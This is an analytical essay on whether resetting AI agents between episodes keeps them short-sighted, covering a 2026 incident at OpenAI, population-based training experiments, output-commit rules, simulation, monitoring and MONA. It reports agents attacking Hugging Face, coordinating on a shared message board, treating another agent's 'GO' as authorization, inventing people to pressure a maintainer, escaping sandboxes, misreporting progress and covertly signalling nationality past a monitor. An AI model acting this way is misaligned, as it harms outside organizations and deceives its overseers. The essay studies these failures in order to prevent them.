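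With ordinary training, learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique in which several learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies their settings. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though the rewards had not changed. The program ranked learners by their score in the last round of each interval, and that score depended partly on the round before. A learner that habitually cooperated therefore entered the last round with an advantage, because it had given up some reward in the previous round.

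Population-based training produced cooperation even when each interval lasted only one round, so Krueger and colleagues suspected a second cause. To isolate it, they tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, with no population and no credit for later rounds. In three of five runs, the learner still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

This happens because the learner tends to repeat its previous choice. Cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −½. The learner therefore overvalues cooperation, because it credits its current choice with a benefit that came from its previous one. As a result, it acts as if it were looking ahead, although no part of the algorithm does so.

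Something similar could happen with a message board. Suppose that some agents explore the package store, read the notes there and add their own, while other agents do neither. With the earlier numbers, the explorers gain 3 points by reading and lose 1 by writing, so they score 2 points higher than the others. If training rewards everything an agent did in a successful episode, it reinforces the writing along with the reading, even though the writing helped only other agents. Agents that read without writing would score 1 point more than the explorers, so if there were enough of them, training might eventually reinforce reading without writing. This is a possible cause of the July behavior, but OpenAI believes the behavior began with training on tasks that openly allow agents to work together.

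#### More capable learners and separate copies

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news service. Seeing an article makes a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the service became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60 percent accurate. Weaker learners with population-based training changed their users less than equally accurate learners without it, which suggests that a test on a weak model may miss this problem.

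The proposed remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from whatever it left behind. If, in the earlier example, a policy that leaves notes and one that never does take turns for ten episodes, the first loses 1 point in each of its five episodes and never finds a note. The second finds a note in each of its five and gains 15 points. A developer who compares the two will now choose the policy that leaves no notes.

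In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, though learners in some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It was not effective in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another. An operator can run ten separate copies of its own package store, but agents in all ten would act on the same GitHub.

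The learners in these experiments were tiny. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined how often the learner defected, and the researchers deliberately made the test so simple that a learner would find any incentive its training revealed. The experiments show that a selection method can undo myopia without any change to the reward, but not how strong the effect would be in a language model. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best test scores also add selection on top of training. If notes survive between tests, a version that leaves good notes may look better than it is.

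### Two meanings of "episode"

Whether an agent is myopic depends on where its episode ends, which a reset does not determine. The span that training pressures a model to optimize over, which *Scheming AIs* calls the "incentivized episode", can be longer than the "intuitive episode" the designer has in mind.

Suppose the bookshop's owner resets her agent every evening and thinks of each day as an episode. The company that built the agent updates the model once a month, using the shop's total monthly sales as the reward. On the 3rd, the agent spends the day collecting email addresses from customers and sells nothing. That evening's reset erases the agent's notes but not the mailing list, which is outside state. Later runs use the list to sell books, and the monthly update reinforces what the agent did on the 3rd along with everything else.

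The incentivized episode here is a month long. *Scheming AIs* defines a "beyond-episode goal" as one that extends past the incentivized episode, so an agent that plans across thirty resets may not have one. A safety test for beyond-episode goals could correctly find none, and the agent could be myopic by this definition while still doing what the owner thought her resets had prevented.

To find the incentivized episode, a developer has to trace which rewards can change the model's weights and which earlier actions affected those rewards. *Scheming AIs* defines the episode in terms of gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for the weights. But the population-based training in the prisoner's dilemma also copied whole learners without calculating a gradient, and this copying favored cooperation. A developer who looked only at the gradients would have concluded that the episode was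 one round long.

Experiments like the prisoner's dilemma offer a more direct check. A developer could build a small task in which preparing for the next episode lowers reward now and raises it only later, put a model through the company's full training process, and see whether it starts to prepare. If it does, the process either rewards results over a period longer than the designer's episode or has a flaw like the one in Q-learning.

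Even a developer who identifies the episode correctly learns only what training rewards, not what goals the model will acquire. *Scheming AIs* describes two ways a model could come to care about what happens after the episode. In one, training happens to give the model a long-term goal, and the model then tries to score well to pursue it. In the other, the model acquires a long-term goal because having one motivates it to score well. Such a goal raises the reward in the current episode, so training can favor it without crediting any action with reward from another episode. A developer could therefore close every leak during training and still get an agent with long-term goals.

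### What the July agents seemed to care about

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
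| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are right, nearly all the agents wanted something that could help them pass their own task, and about a fifth also wanted to help others.

Some agents even did things that could not help them. On 9 July, an agent suggested that others set up small scripts to report on the scoring process after an agent had submitted its answer. That agent would have stopped running by then, so only its peers could use the report, and a faulty script could make the agent fail its own task. One agent acknowledged that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool" and set up a script anyway.

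The agent that had proposed the scripts behaved differently when its own turn came. It had prepared an ambitious version, then estimated that the script had perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of ruining its submission and less than a 5 percent chance of helping. It deleted the script minutes before submitting, as a myopic agent would also have done.

The agents that took the greatest risks often believed they had already failed. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It worried about giving up its chance, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In terms of the leak, this agent would no longer lose a point by leaving a note. If leaving a note worth 3 to other episodes means losing 1 point, an agent that gives those episodes a weight of 0.01 is worse off by 0.97. If it has no point to lose,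 it gains 0.03. An agent with an impossible task can therefore act on a concern for others that would be too weak to change its behavior if it still hoped to pass.

A perfectly myopic agent with nothing to lose would have no reason to leave the note, or to refuse if somebody asked it to. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point more generally, that removing the incentive for a behavior does not prohibit it, so it may still occur incidentally.

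Agents often made requests of one another on the message board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because this was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first took this as authorization and continued. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four kinds of misaligned behavior behind the incident. An agent that starts its episode with no interest in other agents' episodes can therefore acquire one partway through by reading a message. But some agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

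Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and no clear attempts to free-ride on the group's work, which counts against the idea that the agents helped only because they expected a favor in return. Their generosity may have come from habit rather than a considered view about other episodes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training on tasks gives a model goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, doing the sorts of things that helped it succeed before, and gaining abilities that make it more successful in general. Only the first goal ends with the task. An agent with a habit of sharing what it learns will leave notes in a shared store whether or not it has considered what happens after its run.

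Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI model they used for the analysis often took the perspective of the agent it was reading about, so its account of the agents' motives may be too charitable.

### Helpers that outlast the agent

An agent can also start something outside the environment being reset that keeps acting after the agent's episode ends. This successor might be a program on a rented server, an account that publishes scheduled posts, another company's agent, or a person the agent has hired. The reset stops the agent but not the successor, which may have aims that extend over months or years.

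A myopic agent could easily end up with a successor by seeking help that is useful tonight. Suppose the bookshop's agent is rewarded at midnight for the number of tickets it has sold that day. A student offers to promote the reading on campus and can sell five tickets by midnight, but will accept only a six-month contract as the shop's promoter. A far-sighted agent would weigh the five tickets against six months of wages, but a myopic agent signs because it doesn't care about the wages after midnight. The student then spends half a year building up a following for the shop, contacting other venues and making promises on its behalf.

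Myopia makes this mistake more likely because an agent that ignores later benefits also ignores later costs, as with the button that gives it 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode. The agent also has no reason to clean up. If it has started a program that advertises the reading every hour, switching the program off at five to midnight would take effort without selling any tickets.

A myopic agent may also want a successor because the reward for its episode may not be final when the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues see this danger in an agent that plans to have its stored reward changed from outside the room. The agent would still be maximizing only this episode's reward, but the process that changes the number would have to act after the episode. If people could notice and correct the change, the agent would also have a reason to make the process guard the number for as long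 as anyone might interfere. A short-sighted goal could therefore lead to a process that keeps people away from the computer indefinitely.

More ordinary delays have the same effect. If a person grades the bookshop's agent a week after each run, the agent has an interest in what happens during that week, even though the operator has already reset its environment. A successor could spend the week answering complaints or asking satisfied customers to write to the owner.

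A successor can also create a leak that the agent never intended. The student's new followers make every later announcement more effective, so the next run's expected reward is higher. The agent hired the student for the sake of five tickets, but training that sums rewards across several episodes would still favor hiring the student.

The July scripts are a very limited example of a successor. They kept acting after the agent had stopped, and one of them sent the board the beginning of the exact command that OpenAI used to run the scorer. But they had no aims of their own, and they were in the agent's container, so a reset would have deleted them and left only their reports. The board's founder came closer to the worrying case when it handed its research to an agent with a larger budget, though the new agent was another run of the same test and would also end. In neither example did an agent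 deliberately set up a successor to pursue a longer-term goal than its own, so the argument for that danger is still theoretical.

### How much the incidents count against the plan

A defender of resets could reply that even a permanent effect gives an agent no reason to look beyond its current run if it never affects a later one. This is correct for an agent that cares only about reward. Most of the AI Village's thank-you notes, for example, probably had no influence on how well any later run did. The defender only needs such influence to be zero or too small to be worth the agent's effort.

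It is hard to know that the leak is small. OpenAI's developers had not expected a package store to connect one run with another. An operator would have to consider everything that an agent can write to and a later run can read, including what other people pass on, such as the hall manager's opinion of the bookshop. The leak can also grow after the agent has gone. An abandoned GitHub account has no effect on later runs until one of them finds the password. Even a leak of zero does not protect against an agent that has acquired a goal in the outside world, because its goal is the lasting effect itself.

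Another fair objection is that nobody built the 2026 models to be myopic. OpenAI wanted its agents to be persistent and trained them to work together. It gave each run a separate container to isolate the agents, not to shape their goals. OpenAI was not trying to enforce myopia through resets, so the July incidents were not a test of that plan. They are strong evidence that separate containers did not isolate episodes, regardless of the agents' goals. They are much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if its developer had closed every leak throughout training. The 2020 experiments are more relevant to that question because their learners did have a myopic objective, but those learners are much less like a modern agent.

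The last objection is that most of the agents were only trying to pass their own task. OpenAI describes the July intrusion as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation, and the motives that Wijk and colleagues collected are mostly consistent with that. If so, the intrusion is poor evidence of long-range planning. It still shows that short-sighted agents can be dangerous, because an agent that cared only about its own episode had a reason to join the attack as long as it hoped to learn something useful before its run ended.

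Long runs make that hope more reasonable. In the earlier example, a note that loses the agent 1 point and may bring a reply worth 3 is worthwhile if the chance of a reply in time is above one third. An agent that stops after ten minutes will rarely get an answer, but many of the July agents ran for days alongside hundreds of others. Resetting their containers at the end would have come too late to affect this calculation, so even perfectly myopic agents might have built the board.

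A fairer test of the plan would train two copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy would have a shared store that keeps its contents between episodes, and the other would have one that the operator empties each time. No two runs would overlap, so neither copy could get a reply from an agent working at the same time. The developer would then give both copies a store that keeps its contents and count the notes they leave. If the copy trained with the emptied store left far fewer notes, emptying the store would have had an effect that lasted after the emptying stopped. If both left about the same number, the habit of leaving notes must have come from something else, such as training to collaborate, and emptying the store would not have prevented it.

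## Ways to hold effects back or remove their payoff

Only the owner of a shared store can empty it, and doing so removes notes only after agents have written them. An operator can act earlier by holding an agent's messages until someone has checked them, giving the agent simulated recipients, or training it so that it gains nothing from the later effects of its actions.

### Releasing a message only when nobody will go back

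Research on crash recovery has a rule for when a system may send a message to the outside world. When a computer in a network crashes, it restarts from a saved state, and the other computers may also have to return to earlier states to keep their records consistent. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that the outside world cannot be returned to an earlier state. For example, a printer cannot remove a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot take back money it has dispensed.

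Suppose a bank's computer approves a withdrawal of €100, crashes, and restarts from a state it saved a minute earlier. The customer has the €100, but the computer has no record of the withdrawal. To prevent this, before the system releases any output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, so that it never returns to an earlier one. This is called the output commit problem, a term that Elnozahy and colleagues credit to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

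An ordinary system can meet this condition by saving its inputs on a disk that survives crashes, then replaying them after a crash to reach the same state. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent, describes one such method, in which computers can keep working with inputs they have not yet saved. The system holds back only the messages that would leave it, until it has saved every input they depend on.

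Replay requires a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs. Language models often don't, and an operator who resets an agent usually wants to discard what it did rather than repeat it. For an agent, the rule therefore has to depend on what the operator decides. An email, for example, can be sent once the operator has decided never to restore a state from before the agent wrote it.

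The bookshop's owner could apply this rule with an email queue outside the agent's sandbox. The mail software stores the agent's emails there until she reviews the episode. If she approves, the software sends them and she deletes the older snapshots. If she finds a mistake, she deletes the queue and restores the snapshot. On the morning when the agent confused the 12th with the 19th, all 45 invitations would still have been in the queue at noon. She could have read them in 15 minutes, at 20 seconds each, and caught the wrong date before anyone received it. She would have to hold the booking, the deposit and the announcement in the same way.

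Waiting until the end of the episode also gives mistakes time to show. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through and typically took another 67 percent of the run to become visible. In a 100-step run with those values, the agent would make its mistake at step 18 and could send an email at step 30, but the first symptom wouldn't appear until step 85.

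In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer could have found this evidence, though a busy shop owner might still miss it.

#### Why tasks that need a reply suffer

Elnozahy and colleagues measure how long protecting output delays sending a message and how much the precautions slow the system down. The delay can be very long if an agent's messages have to wait for a human.

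Suppose the agent has to ask the hall which evenings are free. The owner will release the question only after reviewing the episode, but the agent can't finish the episode without the answer. She can break the deadlock by making each message a separate episode. If the agent needs four exchanges with the hall and the owner reviews the queue once a day, a booking that could have taken an afternoon takes four days, and another customer may take the 19th in the meantime.

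The patent describes a similar problem with outside devices that expect an acknowledgement. The system withholds the acknowledgement because it is also output, and the device may time out. One solution in the patent is to send two acknowledgements, an early one confirming only that the message has arrived and a later one confirming that the system has saved it. The owner could likewise let the agent send a fixed sentence confirming receipt, and hold back anything that commits the shop.

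Splitting the task also delays the hall's answer until the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode then has no reason to ask a useful question unless someone rewards the question before the answer comes.

### Imitation guests and imitation money

If the recipients are simulated, an agent can get replies within seconds without affecting anyone outside. A mock mail server accepts the invitations, a program replies as the hall's manager, and a mock bank moves imaginary euros. The operator then resets them all along with the agent. Tallam mentions AgentDojo, a test environment with realistic email, banking and travel tasks. Researchers use it to study attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

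A reset has to restore the mock services as well as the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring only the agent would have left the account with the wrong name, and the next run might have messaged the wrong Alex Turner. The operator could restore the account too because the company was simulated.

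Simulation also allows researchers to study agents that are too dangerous to connect to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. Anthropic then tested the model in scenarios where another language model generated the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside organizations. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Making this comparison on real networks would have required letting the model attack real organizations.

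#### What a simulation leaves out

AISI gave its agents real internet access in July because it wanted to measure its agents' abilities under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and because the agents needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

An operator can supply tools without internet access by preparing a store of downloads that agents can only read. The internet's realism is harder to replace, because a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. AISI had not anticipated that an agent would invent people to pressure a software maintainer, and a simulation without a maintainer would not have revealed this behavior. But the real maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test, and the attack failed partly because the maintainer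 was careful. Another model playing the maintainer would probably have been enough to show that the agent was willing to deceive someone.

A convincing simulation becomes dangerous if the model can reach real systems from it. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, it had told its models that they were in a simulation, and by its account they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. Mythos 5 took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged, and it took the automated scanners that installed its package for scripted actors. Anthropic's later experiments cast doubt on how firmly the model believed this, but its instructions had given it the simulation as an explanation to fall back on.

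Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network and makes the claim false.

All of this protects third parties only during training and testing. The bookshop eventually has to invite real guests, who will remember the invitation.

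### Fewer connections, and someone who can refuse

After the July incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI restricted their agents' access to the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is limiting outgoing traffic from its research computers to approved destinations, and its riskiest runs can use only a service that supplies cached web content. Opening a live web page sends a request to someone else's server, so a strict message queue would have to delay reading as well as writing. Cached pages avoid this delay because agents can read them without sending such a request.

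Anthropic asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work without internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in its tests. Both also check that tasks are solvable, because tasks that seemed impossible contributed to the July incidents. For a similar reason, OpenAI will more often reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

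#### Stopping an agent before or after it acts

The three organizations have also added monitoring, but it can prevent an irreversible effect only if the response comes in time. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitors that read agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluations with tools. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI expects on-call staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

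That would have made a big difference in an intrusion that lasted days. But at the pace of the busiest day, the agents would have taken roughly 160 more actions in half an hour, and a pause would not have undone those actions.

Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions. Blocking an action prevents effects that would otherwise need repair, but the monitor has to recognize the action from the request alone, without seeing its results.

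OpenAI's programming tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked.

Besides allowing or refusing an action, Tallam's permission system can pause the agent, pass the decision to a human, or defer the action until some condition holds. The bookshop's software could have held the public announcement until the author confirmed the date, which would have exposed the mistake. Tallam's software made each decision in less than ten microseconds, so nearly all the delay in such a system comes from waiting for people.

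People also get tired of being asked for approval. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. An owner who has approved 40 correct invitations may not read the 41st. Asking only about irreversible actions reduces the number of requests, if the software correctly identifies which actions are irreversible.

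The restrictions interrupted training at the companies. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A small business that uses an agent to write to customers can't remove the agent's outside connections, because the agent needs them to do the job.

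### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Even an agent that can reach outside systems has less reason to plant something there for later if its training never rewards the results. One older approach penalizes side effects, meaning changes that the task does not require. A cleaning robot might earn 10 points for reaching some dirt and lose 5 for knocking over a vase on the way.

This works when the scoring software can observe the vase. The bookshop's software can compare the shop's files and bank balance before and after an episode, but it can't observe the hall manager's staff plans or what 45 guests believe. Penalizing only observable changes may make things worse, because an agent that loses a point for every email but nothing for an unlogged phone call has a reason to phone instead.

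Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that does not require anyone to measure effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were concerned with multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at step $i$ that maximizes the expected value of

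$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A MONA agent maximizes only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

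In ordinary training, an agent that asks a hall about free evenings earns nothing for the question itself. It learns to ask because a successful booking brings a reward later. With MONA, the overseer rates how sensible the question is as soon as the agent has written it, and the hall's answer does not change the rating. MONA could therefore train an agent whose messages wait in a queue.

#### Three tests

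In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly. Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if the problem is to recognize prime numbers, an agent can test only numbers that are not prime and then write code that always answers no. These agents earned high rewards, but their code did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

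In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Agents with ordinary training learned to covertly signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA agents did not use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

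The last test was a simple grid game, in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. When the camera sees a box go in, it ends the game. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original researchers' released data and adds a small trial of his own, in which a simple trained model replaced the perfect forecasts:

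| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained model's forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have improved its performance or brought the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent in the grid game could still behave well with errors added to its forecasts if it looked a few steps ahead, but it cheated again when it looked too far ahead.

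#### When results get back into the reward

Approval must remain a forecast, given before the results of an action are known. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the copy to better decisions. The bookshop's owner would make the same mistake if she waited a week to see how many tickets an invitation had sold before rating it. The agent would again gain from anything that raised sales that week, including effects she didn't know about.

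Using a simulation to produce the approval is a partial compromise. Farquhar and colleagues note that training then gives an agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulation lacks. For example, if simulated guests forget everything between episodes, training can't reward the agent for what real guests would remember. But the agent can still learn to exploit whatever the simulation includes.

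#### The motive goes, but the email stays

MONA can remove a motive that resets leave in place. In the earlier example, an agent gives up 1 point to leave a note because another run may reply before the episode ends. Under MONA, any reward from that later reply does not count toward the choice to write the note, so writing it loses the agent a point unless the overseer approves of leaving notes. This is true even if the shared store keeps its contents for years, because MONA changes the training calculation without changing the store.

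For the same reason, MONA does not undo or block anything. If an agent leaves a note anyway, later runs can find it. If the overseer also believes the reading is on the 12th, she will approve the invitations, and 45 guests will get the wrong date.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of the agent's incentives, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so a developer has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A model may also still pursue a long plan because of habits or goals acquired elsewhere in training.

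An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which an overseer would have rated poorly because it looked like a blunder even to top players, but which turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for the models of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those models' mistakes. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents used a message board for weeks before incident responders understood what it was.

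A developer could also accidentally restore the payoff by training several versions of an agent with MONA and keeping the one that sells the most tickets. This kind of selection led Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners to prepare for the next round. To avoid it, the developer would have to use the overseer's forecasts to choose between versions as well as to train them, and sometimes release an agent that sells fewer tickets.
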